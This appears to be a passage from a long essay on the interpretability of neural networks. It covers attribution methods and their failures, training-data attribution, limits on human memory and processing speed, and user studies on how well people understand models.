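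Layers also counteract one another in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the contributions of different layers on about 100,000 tokens of text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for contributions in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven families of open models, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so on average each layer partly reversed what the previous one had written. Layers further apart did not show this pattern. In one model, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%, which suggests that the model learned it.

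Patrawala and colleagues also found that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution. Ablating a layer therefore removes some of the next layer's correction along with the contribution, while a measure based only on what the layer wrote includes material that the next layer deletes. They interpret the pattern as layers adding candidate features and the next layers removing the unsuitable ones. This is a conjecture, but the measurement problem exists either way. The pattern was missing from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so it is not a necessary feature of language models.

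### Does the map depend on the network?

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network actually computes. It is difficult to measure because nobody knows the correct scores to compare the explanation with. One can at least check whether an explanation changes when the network does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two such tests for saliency maps, which are attributions drawn as pictures with the important pixels highlighted.

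The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared each new map with the original. The second test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise them. That network gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of its training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

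Maps from the plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer of an image network. But Guided Backpropagation, which calculates the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the rectifiers, produced almost the same map when the weights were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a neural network.

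After Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's top layers, Integrated Gradients ranked the pixels, from most negative to most positive, in an order almost unrelated to the original. But the outline of the bird in one test picture was still visible. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline, so with a blank baseline a blank pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. The object's shape therefore appears in any such map, and a person who judges the map by eye may think the shape reflects what the network learned.

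Durán and Jongsma make the same complaint about explanation tools as about audits. They argue that a heatmap gives someone an appealing picture but no justification for believing that it represents the workings of the network, because the tool that drew it is opaque too. The randomisation tests support their warning about appealing pictures, but also show that we can learn something about a tool without first making it transparent. The gradient is not a mysterious procedure either, since its definition takes one line. The difficulty is mostly in knowing which questions we can use it to answer.

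Randomisation tests also have limits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that their results depend on the task. In its experiments on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied a randomisation test to the maps from its own image classifier. The maps changed a lot, and the paper concludes that they highlight what the model really sees. That conclusion is too strong. Failing the test is good evidence against a map, but passing doesn't show that the map is faithful, because a map that coloured the pixels by some arbitrary function of the weights would also change.

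### How often the methods disagree in practice

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of them, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction, but paid little attention to the exact scores, which different methods calculate on different scales.

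Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset had seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, with a label of high or low risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the seven facts were negatively correlated for several defendants. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words in the same position.

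For images, how closely the methods agreed depended on what counted as a feature. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one input, agreed closely with a version of SHAP when both scored whole patches of the picture (rank correlation 0.90). SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 with Integrated Gradients, another gradient method, when both scored single pixels.

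For the defendants, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. We would expect this from the example of the three-input unit, because the gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to a small change, while the other two estimate how much each feature contributed compared with a baseline.

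Complexity may add to the disagreement. The methods disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression, a linear model, and they disagreed more on a loan dataset with 20 features than on the defendant dataset, which had seven. But they still disagreed about logistic regression, so the complexity of networks cannot be the only cause.

In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks partly for agreement between explanation methods, so that the designer can control how much the methods disagree. This could spare users some confusion, but it would not show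 that the methods are right about the network, since two methods can agree and both miss what drove an output.

### Why some scores cannot settle the question

Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance that the bank will approve a loan, and income has a positive score for one applicant. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large group of methods including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, this score may be no help in determining whether a higher income would improve the applicant's chances.

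The proof concerns methods with two properties that people usually regard as strengths. A method is *complete* if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(f, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the input and $\mu$ the baseline, which may be a single point or a distribution. A method is *linear*, in their sense, if it scores features separately when they do not interact. When the output is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would have in a model containing only that feature's term.

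If a model uses only income, linearity lets us ignore the other features, and completeness makes income's score the output at the applicant's income minus the output at the baseline. Suppose the applicant earns 40,000 and the baseline is an income of 0. In model A, the approval estimate rises steadily from 0.3 at the baseline to 0.5 at 40,000 and keeps rising. In model B, it rises from 0.3 to 0.6 at 30,000, then falls to 0.5 at 40,000 and keeps falling. Income scores 0.2 in both models, but earning a little more would raise the estimate in model A and lower it in model B.

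Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any feature, any input and any two kinds of behaviour near that input, on two assumptions. The baseline must include some values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about, and the class of models must be rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Networks of rectifiers of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. The theorem then limits any rule for deciding between the two behaviours from the scores alone:

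$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the chance that the rule recognises the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance that it recognises the second, each for the least favourable model. In the worst case, the scores are no better than a coin toss, which has 0.5 for both.

This result shows what can happen across a whole class of models, but the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether one could tell from the scores if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on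 the images. The image result may matter less in practice, because the features were single pixels, and few users want to know what happens when one pixel changes.

Some questions can still be answered reliably despite the theorem. The gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, and all the methods work when the model is linear. One can also skip the scores and run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a group of ten pixels affects the output, with no false alarms and more than 90% sensitivity. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but it is manageable for a precise question about a few of them.

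Another option is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives an impossibility result for single-feature scores, even in very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that group scores can succeed there. In the program "$a$ or $b$", removing the pair changes the output from 1 to 0, so the pair scores 1. But someone must still choose which groups to score.

### Which training examples made the difference?

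An explanation can also refer to the training data. A doctor might explain a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on an X-ray, or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard similarly distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot say, on inspection, why it gives a particular output for a given input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say, on inspection, how the training data produced its parameters.

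The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to train the network again without it and see what changes. This is far too expensive to do for every example, so researchers try to estimate the result. Give each of the $n$ training examples a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the example counts normally and 0 if it is absent. Let $f(w)$ be some measurement of the finished network, such as its error on one test image. The influence of example $i$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as $w_i$ moves slightly away from 1, and it gives the estimate

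$$f(w) \approx f(1, \ldots, 1) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i - 1)$$

Suppose the "model" is the average of three training values, 2, 4 and 9, which is 5. Increasing the weight on the 9 raises the average at a rate of (9 − 5)/3, or about 1.33. The formula therefore predicts that removing the 9 would lower the average to 3.67, but it would actually fall to 3. With thousands of values, the estimate for removing one would be almost exact.

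For models like linear regression, a formula gives these influences directly. No such formula exists for deep networks, and the approximations people use instead have often poorly predicted the effect of removing data. The influences in a deep network also depend on how training went, which a network with a single parameter can illustrate.

Suppose the parameter moves halfway towards the target value of each training example in turn, and there are two examples, A with target 1 and B with target 0. If the parameter starts at 0 and A comes first, it moves to 0.5 and then to 0.25. Without A it would have stayed at 0, so A's influence is 0.25. If B comes first, the parameter stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5, so A's influence is 0.5. If the parameter starts at 1 and A comes first, A doesn't move it and so has no influence.

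The same thing happens in a large network because the size of each adjustment depends on the network's current error. An unusual 7 may change many weights if it comes early, but hardly any if the network has already learned from a similar one. Two networks that differ in their starting weights, or only in the order of their examples, can therefore produce the same output because of different training images.

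### Is order enough to make training opaque?

Søgaard argues that sensitivity to the order of the data is sufficient for training-opacity. He tests a property by adding it to a transparent model and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. He starts with naive Bayes, a simple classifier whose parameters are frequencies, such as the proportion of positive reviews that contain the word "good". Anyone can explain such a parameter by counting, and the order of the reviews makes no difference. Counting would still explain each parameter if there were a billion of them, so he concludes that size does not cause training-opacity.

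But a network with only two parameters is training-opaque on his account. Training may have adjusted each parameter on thousands or millions of examples, some of them several times, and the final values may depend on the order of the examples, which developers usually do not record. He makes an exception for methods that learn from one example at a time but are certain to reach the same result in any order, such as ID5R, an algorithm for building decision trees.

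Søgaard's argument shows that a network can be easy to read and still have an obscure history. It is less clear whether order is sufficient to make training opaque. The one-parameter example above is sensitive to order, and anybody can follow it from start to finish. It would become hard to follow after a million steps, or if nobody had written down the order. Losing the record is an avoidable cause of opacity, since a developer can save the order and the starting weights. The number of steps would still be a problem, and that looks like algorithmic complexity again, with training examples and updates as the elements instead of parameters. So Søgaard seems right that the number of parameters is not what makes training opaque, but the number of examples and updates probably explains much of the opacity.

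### What data attribution can do now

Recent work supports the idea that a complete record helps. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that if training involves chance, no method can fully predict how a particular network would have turned out with different data, because part of the variation comes from the random choices. Earlier methods could therefore at best predict the average behavior of networks over many training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights and the order of the data, so that the same data always produces the same network, and study that network alone.

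Their method then calculates the exact influence of each example by working backwards through the whole training run. At every step, it finds how much the example changed the parameters and how much that change affected the final result. In the one-parameter network that started at 0 and saw the 1 first, the 1 moved the parameter by 0.5 and the next step halved that effect, so its influence is 0.25. The method does the same for all the parameters of a real network, over thousands of steps.

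To test it, they removed random sets of training examples, retrained the network each time and compared the actual error with the predicted one. For an image classifier with 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation between the two was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. These are strong results for a problem that had seemed nearly hopeless in deep networks.

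However, explaining a single output with this method takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, so explaining 1,000 outputs would take as much as several thousand training runs. The method also requires training in which small changes to the data have smooth effects. Standard training often lacks this property, and one workaround is to begin the analysis a few hundred steps in, which ignores the influence of everything before that point. The tests on language models covered only fine-tuning, a short additional round of training, and not the much longer pretraining in which a model gets most of its abilities. The method's accuracy also fell when Ilyas and Engstrom removed larger shares of the data, such as 20%.

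The problem with "$a$ or $b$" can also arise here. If the network learns the same thing from two training examples, removing either one may have little effect, while removing both has a large one. The influence formula adds up separate effects, so it would predict a small effect in both cases. Tests with random removals would rarely reveal this error, because a random 1% of the data contains both members of a given pair only about once in 10,000 draws.

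An approach that takes less computation is to search the training data for passages that share words with an output. This can show that a sentence was in the data, which is useful for checking a quotation or finding out whether a model has copied a text, but it does not show that the passage caused the output. If a sentence appears in a thousand documents, a search may find all of them, yet the model might have produced the same words if it had been trained without one of them. A training example may also influence an output without sharing any words with it, as when training on one set of sums improves the answer to another. To show that a source caused an output, researchers have to show that the output would have been different without it, either by retraining the model or by using an estimate checked against retraining.

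## How much can a person hold in mind at once?

A computer can trace every step of a network's computation, but a person still has to make sense of the result. Durán and Jongsma attribute part of this difficulty to human limits on memory, speed and accuracy. They give no measurements of these limits, but psychologists have been measuring such limits since the 1950s.

### Seven items or four

Working memory holds the information a person is currently using, such as the digits to carry in a mental sum. Psychologists count its contents in chunks. A chunk is a group of items that someone remembers as one unit because the group is already familiar. The seven letters of "network" are one chunk to a fluent reader of English, but seven random letters may be seven chunks.

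In 1956 the psychologist George Miller pointed out that people can recall about seven chunks of information immediately after hearing or seeing them, and can sort things such as musical tones into about six or seven categories. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, he was cautious about whether the similarity between the two limits was more than a coincidence.

Later estimates are lower. People remember seven items partly by grouping them and partly by drawing on long-term memory. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories* reports that when experimenters minimise both, the limit is four, give or take one. The psychologist Nelson Cowan argued for this figure in 2001, and his 2010 paper *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the limit at three to five meaningful items in young adults.

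Psychologists still disagree about why the limit exists. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two main theories. In the first, working memory has about four slots, and people forget whatever does not fit. In the second, people can hold any number of items, but the items share a fixed resource, so each becomes less precise as the number grows. Someone trying to remember ten weights would forget some of them under the first theory and remember all ten imprecisely under the second.

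People also forget which item goes with which, even when they remember the items themselves. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave participants lists of words and tested them on one word chosen at random. They made more mistakes with longer lists, mostly by choosing another word from the same list and very rarely by choosing one that had not been on it.

This kind of mistake would matter a great deal in reading a network. For the three-input unit described earlier, someone who remembered all three weights but swapped the first and last would get an output of about 0.92 instead of 0.65.

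### Variables that interact

To explain a network's output, a person has to keep track of how the inputs combine as well as their individual values. In an image, for example, the effect of one pixel depends on the other pixels. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction.

Suppose fertiliser makes a plant grow 4 cm taller if it gets plenty of water, but only 1 cm taller if it gets little. The difference of 3 cm is a two-way interaction between fertiliser and water. If these figures are for plants in full sun, and the difference is only 1 cm in the shade, there is also a three-way interaction of 2 cm. A four-way interaction would mean that this last figure depends on something else, such as the soil. For $k$ variables with two settings each, the interaction is

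$$I_k = \sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^k} (-1)^{k-|x|}\, y(x)$$

where $y(x)$ is the result for one combination of settings and $|x|$ is the number of variables set to 1. A three-way interaction depends on eight results, a four-way interaction on 16, and a five-way interaction on 32.

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and three colleagues asked people to interpret graphs of such interactions. They chose interactions because a person has to consider all the variables together and can't easily split the problem into smaller ones. *Juggling Info* (2005) reports that they also presented the graphs in a way that prevented chunking. The participants were academics used to interpreting this type of data, according to the blog post *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005).

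The participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way ones. Halford had stated a limit of about four variables several years earlier, in a University of Queensland announcement (1998), so he did not choose the number to fit these results.

This experiment is probably the closest laboratory match to reading a network, because the difficulty lay in how the variables combine. The participants' task was easier in one way, since each graph involved only a few variables, while a single hidden unit in the digit network has 64 inputs. But they had to reach a judgement in their heads, whereas someone studying a network can take notes and work on it for years. The experiment therefore shows how much people can combine in a single unaided judgement, which is less than they can eventually work out.

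In its report on the experiment, the University of Queensland (2005) warned that overloaded workers may simplify a task by leaving something out, and so make the wrong decision. Someone who explains a network's output by pointing to the two or three highest-scoring pixels may be doing the same thing.

### Ten bits a second

People are also slow. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question with equally likely answers. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, which puts the typist at about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when the text is a random string of characters.

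People seem to take in information slowly even when the speed of their fingers doesn't matter. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded inspected his cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in roughly 12 bits per second. A memory champion studied pages of binary digits for five minutes and later recalled 1,467 of them, or 4.9 bits per second. That is enough digits to encode about 92 16-bit parameters.

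These rates depend on what one counts and in what units. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate covers only choices that affect the result of a task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard. Speech carries about 39 bits per second if one counts sounds but about 13 if one counts words, according to figures collected in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025).

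The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. In 2025 he and his colleague Pruszynski published a response, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. But he had also told the newspaper that their argument about conscious tasks was "pretty airtight". Reading a network is a conscious task, so his objection makes little difference here.

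The table applies several of Zheng and Meister's rates to a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters, assuming that someone reads 24 hours a day.

| Activity | Bits per second | Time to take in a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 103,000 years |
| Typing English | 10 | 51,000 years |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 | 29,000 years |
| Speech, counted by sounds | 39 | 13,000 years |
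| Recognising objects, highest estimate | 50 | 10,000 years |

Each parameter takes up 16 bits of storage, but may carry less information if the parameters are partly predictable from one another, as English letters are. Even if each carried only one bit, a person would need about 3,200 years to take in a trillion parameters at the typist's rate of 10 bits per second. In a hundred years without sleep, that person would take in less than 4 gigabytes, while the model's parameters fill about 2,000 gigabytes.

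At 10 bits per second, a person could read the digit network's 1,885 parameters in only about 50 minutes, yet people who have read them all still can't say why the network classified an image as a 7. Slow reading therefore can't be the whole explanation for opacity.

Our eyes take in information far faster than we can use it. Zheng and Meister calculate that the colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, enough for a trillion parameters in under three hours. The early stages of vision process this information in parallel. Even so, a good picture of the weights would not make the network understandable, because the brain discards nearly all the detail and people mostly notice what they already know how to recognise. Burrell's pictures of the digit network's weights showed nothing they could recognise.

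Deliberate thought also seems to follow one line at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a great advantage. Similarly, a reader tracing a pixel's influence through the digit network has to follow 25 routes to each output one by one, while the network computes them together.

### Overestimating one's own understanding

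People do not always notice when something is too complex for them to understand. In Halford's experiment, participants' confidence fell along with their performance as the interactions became more complex, but people often overestimate how well they understand familiar machines.

People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 with a procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. They taught people to use a seven-point scale and asked them to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation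 the illusion of explanatory depth.

Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have found this illusion in both experts and novices. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants.

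*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. It seems easy to make the same mistake about neural networks. An engineer may know the whole backpropagation procedure and how to train a network, adjust it and get good answers from it, but be unable to say what a single hidden unit contributes to an output. The experiments on zips don't prove that engineers make this mistake about networks, but they give us a reason to be careful with what people say about their own understanding. Whether a network is opaque to someone depends on what they can explain or predict. Some experiments test this by showing people a model and asking them to predict its output.

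Easy access to information may worsen the illusion of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that people may think they know whatever they can easily look up or ask an AI system about. Someone with a network's weights in a file may likewise feel closer to understanding the network than they are.

### What experts can do

A person who can hold only four chunks in mind can still hold more than four facts, because a chunk can contain several. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. When the position came from a real game, a master recalled many more pieces than a beginner. When the pieces were placed at random, most of this advantage disappeared. The master did better because he recognised arrangements that often occur in games, not because he had a better memory in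 general.

Memory athletes can memorise material that has no natural pattern. The champion in Zheng and Meister's card example studied a shuffled pack for 12.74 seconds and recalled the order of all 52 cards several minutes later. Memory athletes typically imagine walking through a familiar place and putting the items along the route, which gives random material a structure they already know. This training might let someone memorise every weight in the digit network. But they would know no more than someone with a printout, because the imagined walk preserves the order of the weights without showing how they combine.

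Chunking helps more when a single chunk captures how the variables combine. For example, a rectifier with 64 weights of 1 and a bias of −63, whose inputs are pixels that are either white (0) or black (1), outputs 1 if all 64 pixels are black and 0 otherwise. This is a 64-way interaction, because changing any pixel affects the output only if all the others are black. Yet anyone can understand it, because "the image is completely black" is a single idea. Halford's limit of about four variables therefore applies to relationships that a person can't restate more simply.

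Most hidden units come with no such description. After years of study, an expert might learn to recognise the patterns in one network, just as a chess player learns common positions. But a chess player uses the same patterns in every game, whereas two networks that start from different random weights may end up with different ones, so what the expert learned from one network might be little help with the next. Researchers who look for recurring features and circuits inside networks are, in effect, looking for chunks that people could learn. The limit on working memory matters less as they find more of them.

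### Paper and computers

Working on paper can make up for a poor memory. A person can calculate a five-way interaction by writing down the 32 results, putting a plus sign in front of half of them and a minus sign in front of the rest, and adding them up. This takes 31 additions and subtractions, and anyone who is careful will get the right answer. The academics who did no better than chance with a five-way interaction in their heads could presumably have calculated one on paper.

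Writing things down works because it breaks one large judgement into many small ones. In a written sum, each addition involves only two numbers, and the running total is kept on the page. A network's forward pass can be divided into small steps just as easily, so limited memory doesn't stop anyone from following a small network's computation.

A person can complete a calculation correctly without understanding the result. At the end of the plant calculation, they can say that the five-way interaction is 2 cm, but they may have to go back through all the conditions to say what this means for a gardener. With a network, they would have thousands of correct subtotals and still no short statement of what made the difference.

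Computers remove the problem of speed, but a person can still take in only a small part of what a computer records, so someone has to choose which part to examine. A better screen or a larger notebook does not make an NP-hard search easier or settle what an attribution score should measure.

A short answer can be useful even when the search for it is difficult. If a computer search shows that the network's output changed every time a certain patch of the image was blank, people can understand that result and check it on more images.

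### Dividing the work

Durán and Jongsma claim that not even a group of people can follow a black-box algorithm. Whether a group could at least read one depends on the size of the group. Reading a trillion-parameter model at 10 bits per second without a break would take one person 51,000 years, which is impossible. A million people reading a million parameters each would need about 18 days, which is impractical but possible.

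Several people could divide up a network's weights to read, but combining what they had read would be much harder. Suppose 64 people each take one pixel of the digit network and learn the weights on that pixel's connections. None can say how much their pixel matters to the score for 7 until they know which hidden units are on, and this depends on what the other 63 people know. Each person can report their pixel's contribution to every hidden unit, and somebody can add these up, but they would only be carrying out the forward pass by hand.

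Groups of people understand very complicated things, such as large programs, when each part affects the rest in only a few ways. The information hiding described earlier makes the whole program harder for anyone to know, but lets a team divide the work, because each member needs only a few results from the other parts. By contrast, a layer of a large network may pass 10,000 numbers to the next. If each number takes 16 bits, a person would need more than four hours to read one layer's output for one token.

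A group could do much better if the network broke up into parts with short descriptions. Suppose people could summarise any four neighbouring parameters in one chunk, then do the same with four of those chunks, and so on. Each step would stay within Cowan's limit. Since 4²⁰ is about 1.1 trillion, 20 levels of summaries would cover the entire model, and the digit network would need only six. A person investigating one output could start at the top and look more closely only where it mattered.

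This works only if each summary keeps everything the rest of the network responds to. The obvious divisions, into units or layers, often fail this test because units share features and layers compensate for one another.

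## Do people understand a model better when they are shown all of it?

Some models are so small that all their numbers fit on a page or two, so nobody needs a summary of them. Researchers have given people such models and measured what people could do with them. If a reader who can see the whole model still can't predict what it will do, its size is not the only obstacle to understanding it.

### A spam filter with 1,899 weights

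Burrell tried this with a linear spam filter. The filter has a dictionary of 1,899 words and a weight for each. It adds up the weights of the dictionary words in an email, ignoring their order, and classifies the email as spam if the total passes a threshold. It has no hidden units, so a word's weight means the same thing in every email. A list of the words sorted by weight, and the threshold, describe the filter completely.

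The list was still hard to make sense of. The word "our" counts heavily towards spam, although few people would choose it as a sign of fraud. Burrell also removed "please" and the mention of money from a scam email that the filter had caught. The filter no longer classed the email as spam, because it only checks whether a total is above a threshold. People would probably still recognise the email without those words, because they know the genre, such as the letter from a stranger in Nigeria with a fortune to share.

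Even in this simple model, more than one set of words may have "made the difference". If an email's total is 0.3 above the threshold, removing any set of words whose weights add up to more than 0.3 would change the result, and a long email may contain many such sets. The ranked list shows how much each word counts but not which of these sets to mention.

Burrell concluded that a ranked list of words gives people an incomplete understanding or false reassurance. False reassurance seems the greater danger to me, because a reader who finds a few expected words near the top may assume that the filter reads email as they do. But Burrell examined only one filter herself and did not measure how other readers would interpret the list.

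### Visible and hidden price formulas

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a linear model. One version of the model used only two facts about each apartment:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

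Another version used eight facts, including the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight facts about the same apartments, and the two versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all of them. Any difference between the groups on those apartments therefore came from how the experimenters presented the model.

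The first experiment had 1,250 participants, with about 250 in each of the four groups and another 250 who had no model. After ten practice apartments, the participants with a model guessed what it would predict for twelve new ones. They then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. The reported test statistic corresponds to a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations between them and the other three groups, which is a large effect. But people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with those who saw no formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this second comparison, but they got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices divided by ten.

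Anyone with a calculator could have worked out the eight-feature model's prediction exactly. The participants evidently estimated instead, so the result shows what people tend to do with a formula, not the best they could do. The formula may also have confused them by giving the total number of rooms a negative weight. This allowed for the overlap with bedrooms, but a reader could easily take it for a mistake.

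### Noticing when the model is wrong

People might want to see a model's formula to catch its errors. To test this, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made up an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula prices it at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. A sensible person would expect the real price to be much lower.

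Participants who saw a formula corrected this price less than those who did not. Based on the published variance figures, their estimates were on average about $37,000, or 0.2 standard deviations, closer to the model's price. The effect was larger in the second experiment, about 0.3 standard deviations.

The results were less clear for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for 649,000 dollars, but the two-feature model's prediction was 1,190,000. People with no model estimated the price more accurately than people with one, and people who saw the model's formula did worse than those who had the model without the formula. But seeing the formula made no significant difference on the measure chosen in advance, which was the distance between a person's estimate and the model's prediction.

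In a third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they heard about the model. Seeing the formula then no longer made them worse at correcting the model's errors. A fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and warned half of them when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again stayed closer to the model's inflated price if they saw the formula, but seeing it made no significant difference among people who got the warning.

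Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the strange layout because the visible formula overloaded them with information. The warning's effect fits this explanation. But the two-feature formula contains only three numbers, which is within even the lower estimates of working memory capacity. The formula may instead have made the high price seem reasonable by showing where each part of it came from. The warning also asked people to consider the unusual layout, which may have encouraged them to disagree with the model whether or not they had already noticed the layout.

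Seeing the formula did not help with ordinary apartments either. People followed the simple visible model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, although they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence in the simple visible model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but this difference did not recur in the second.

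### Running a small network by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked people to carry out a model's calculations themselves. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple check and said they had tried their best. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model followed by the logistic function) and a neural network, each trained on made-up data with two to five inputs.

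For the network, participants filled in a worksheet that led them through every multiplication and addition, then marked the answer as yes or no. This task measures simulatability, the degree to which a person can work out a model's output from its inputs and its description. Next, participants saw their completed worksheet and, with no blanks to fill in, said what the answer would be if one input changed slightly. Guessing would be right half the time on each task.

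| Model | Right on the original input | Right after a small change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

With the worksheet, people did almost as well on the network as on logistic regression, and the difference was not statistically significant. But when they had to predict the effect of a small change to the network's input, their score was indistinguishable from guessing.

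One of the worksheets shows what they missed. The inputs are −85 and −17, and the answer is no. The last three hidden units are rectifiers that all output zero. One has weights of zero and a negative bias, so it can never switch on. The totals of the other two are −221 and −85, far too low to switch them on. If the first input changes from −85 to −89, both totals become more negative, so the answer must still be no. Someone who understood what the zeros meant could see this without redoing the whole calculation, but a participant could complete the worksheet correctly without noticing it.

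Mistakes in the first task explain some of the failures in the second. Of the people who calculated the network's output correctly, 61% gave the right answer after the change, compared with 43% of those who had made an error. But for decision trees, 83% of those who got the first task right also got the second right, so the network was harder to reason about even for people who had calculated correctly. Low effort may also have contributed, since people spent much less time on the second task and received $3.50 for a survey that Slack and colleagues expected to take 20 to 30 minutes.

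Slack and colleagues had also predicted that people would be slower and less accurate when a model needed more operations. People were slower, and some took more than half an hour to run a network once. Accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees. Logistic regression and networks showed no clear trend, possibly because they covered a narrower range of operation counts. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only the networks needed that many, so the difficulty could be due to the kind of model rather than the number of operations.

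### New concepts cost more than length

A model's designers might make it easier to read by shortening its description or naming its recurring parts. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared these options using sets of if-then rules. The rules described what imaginary aliens liked to eat or which medicines they needed, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. For example, an alien might want dairy or vegetables if it was calm, or if it was grumpy and the weather was rainy.

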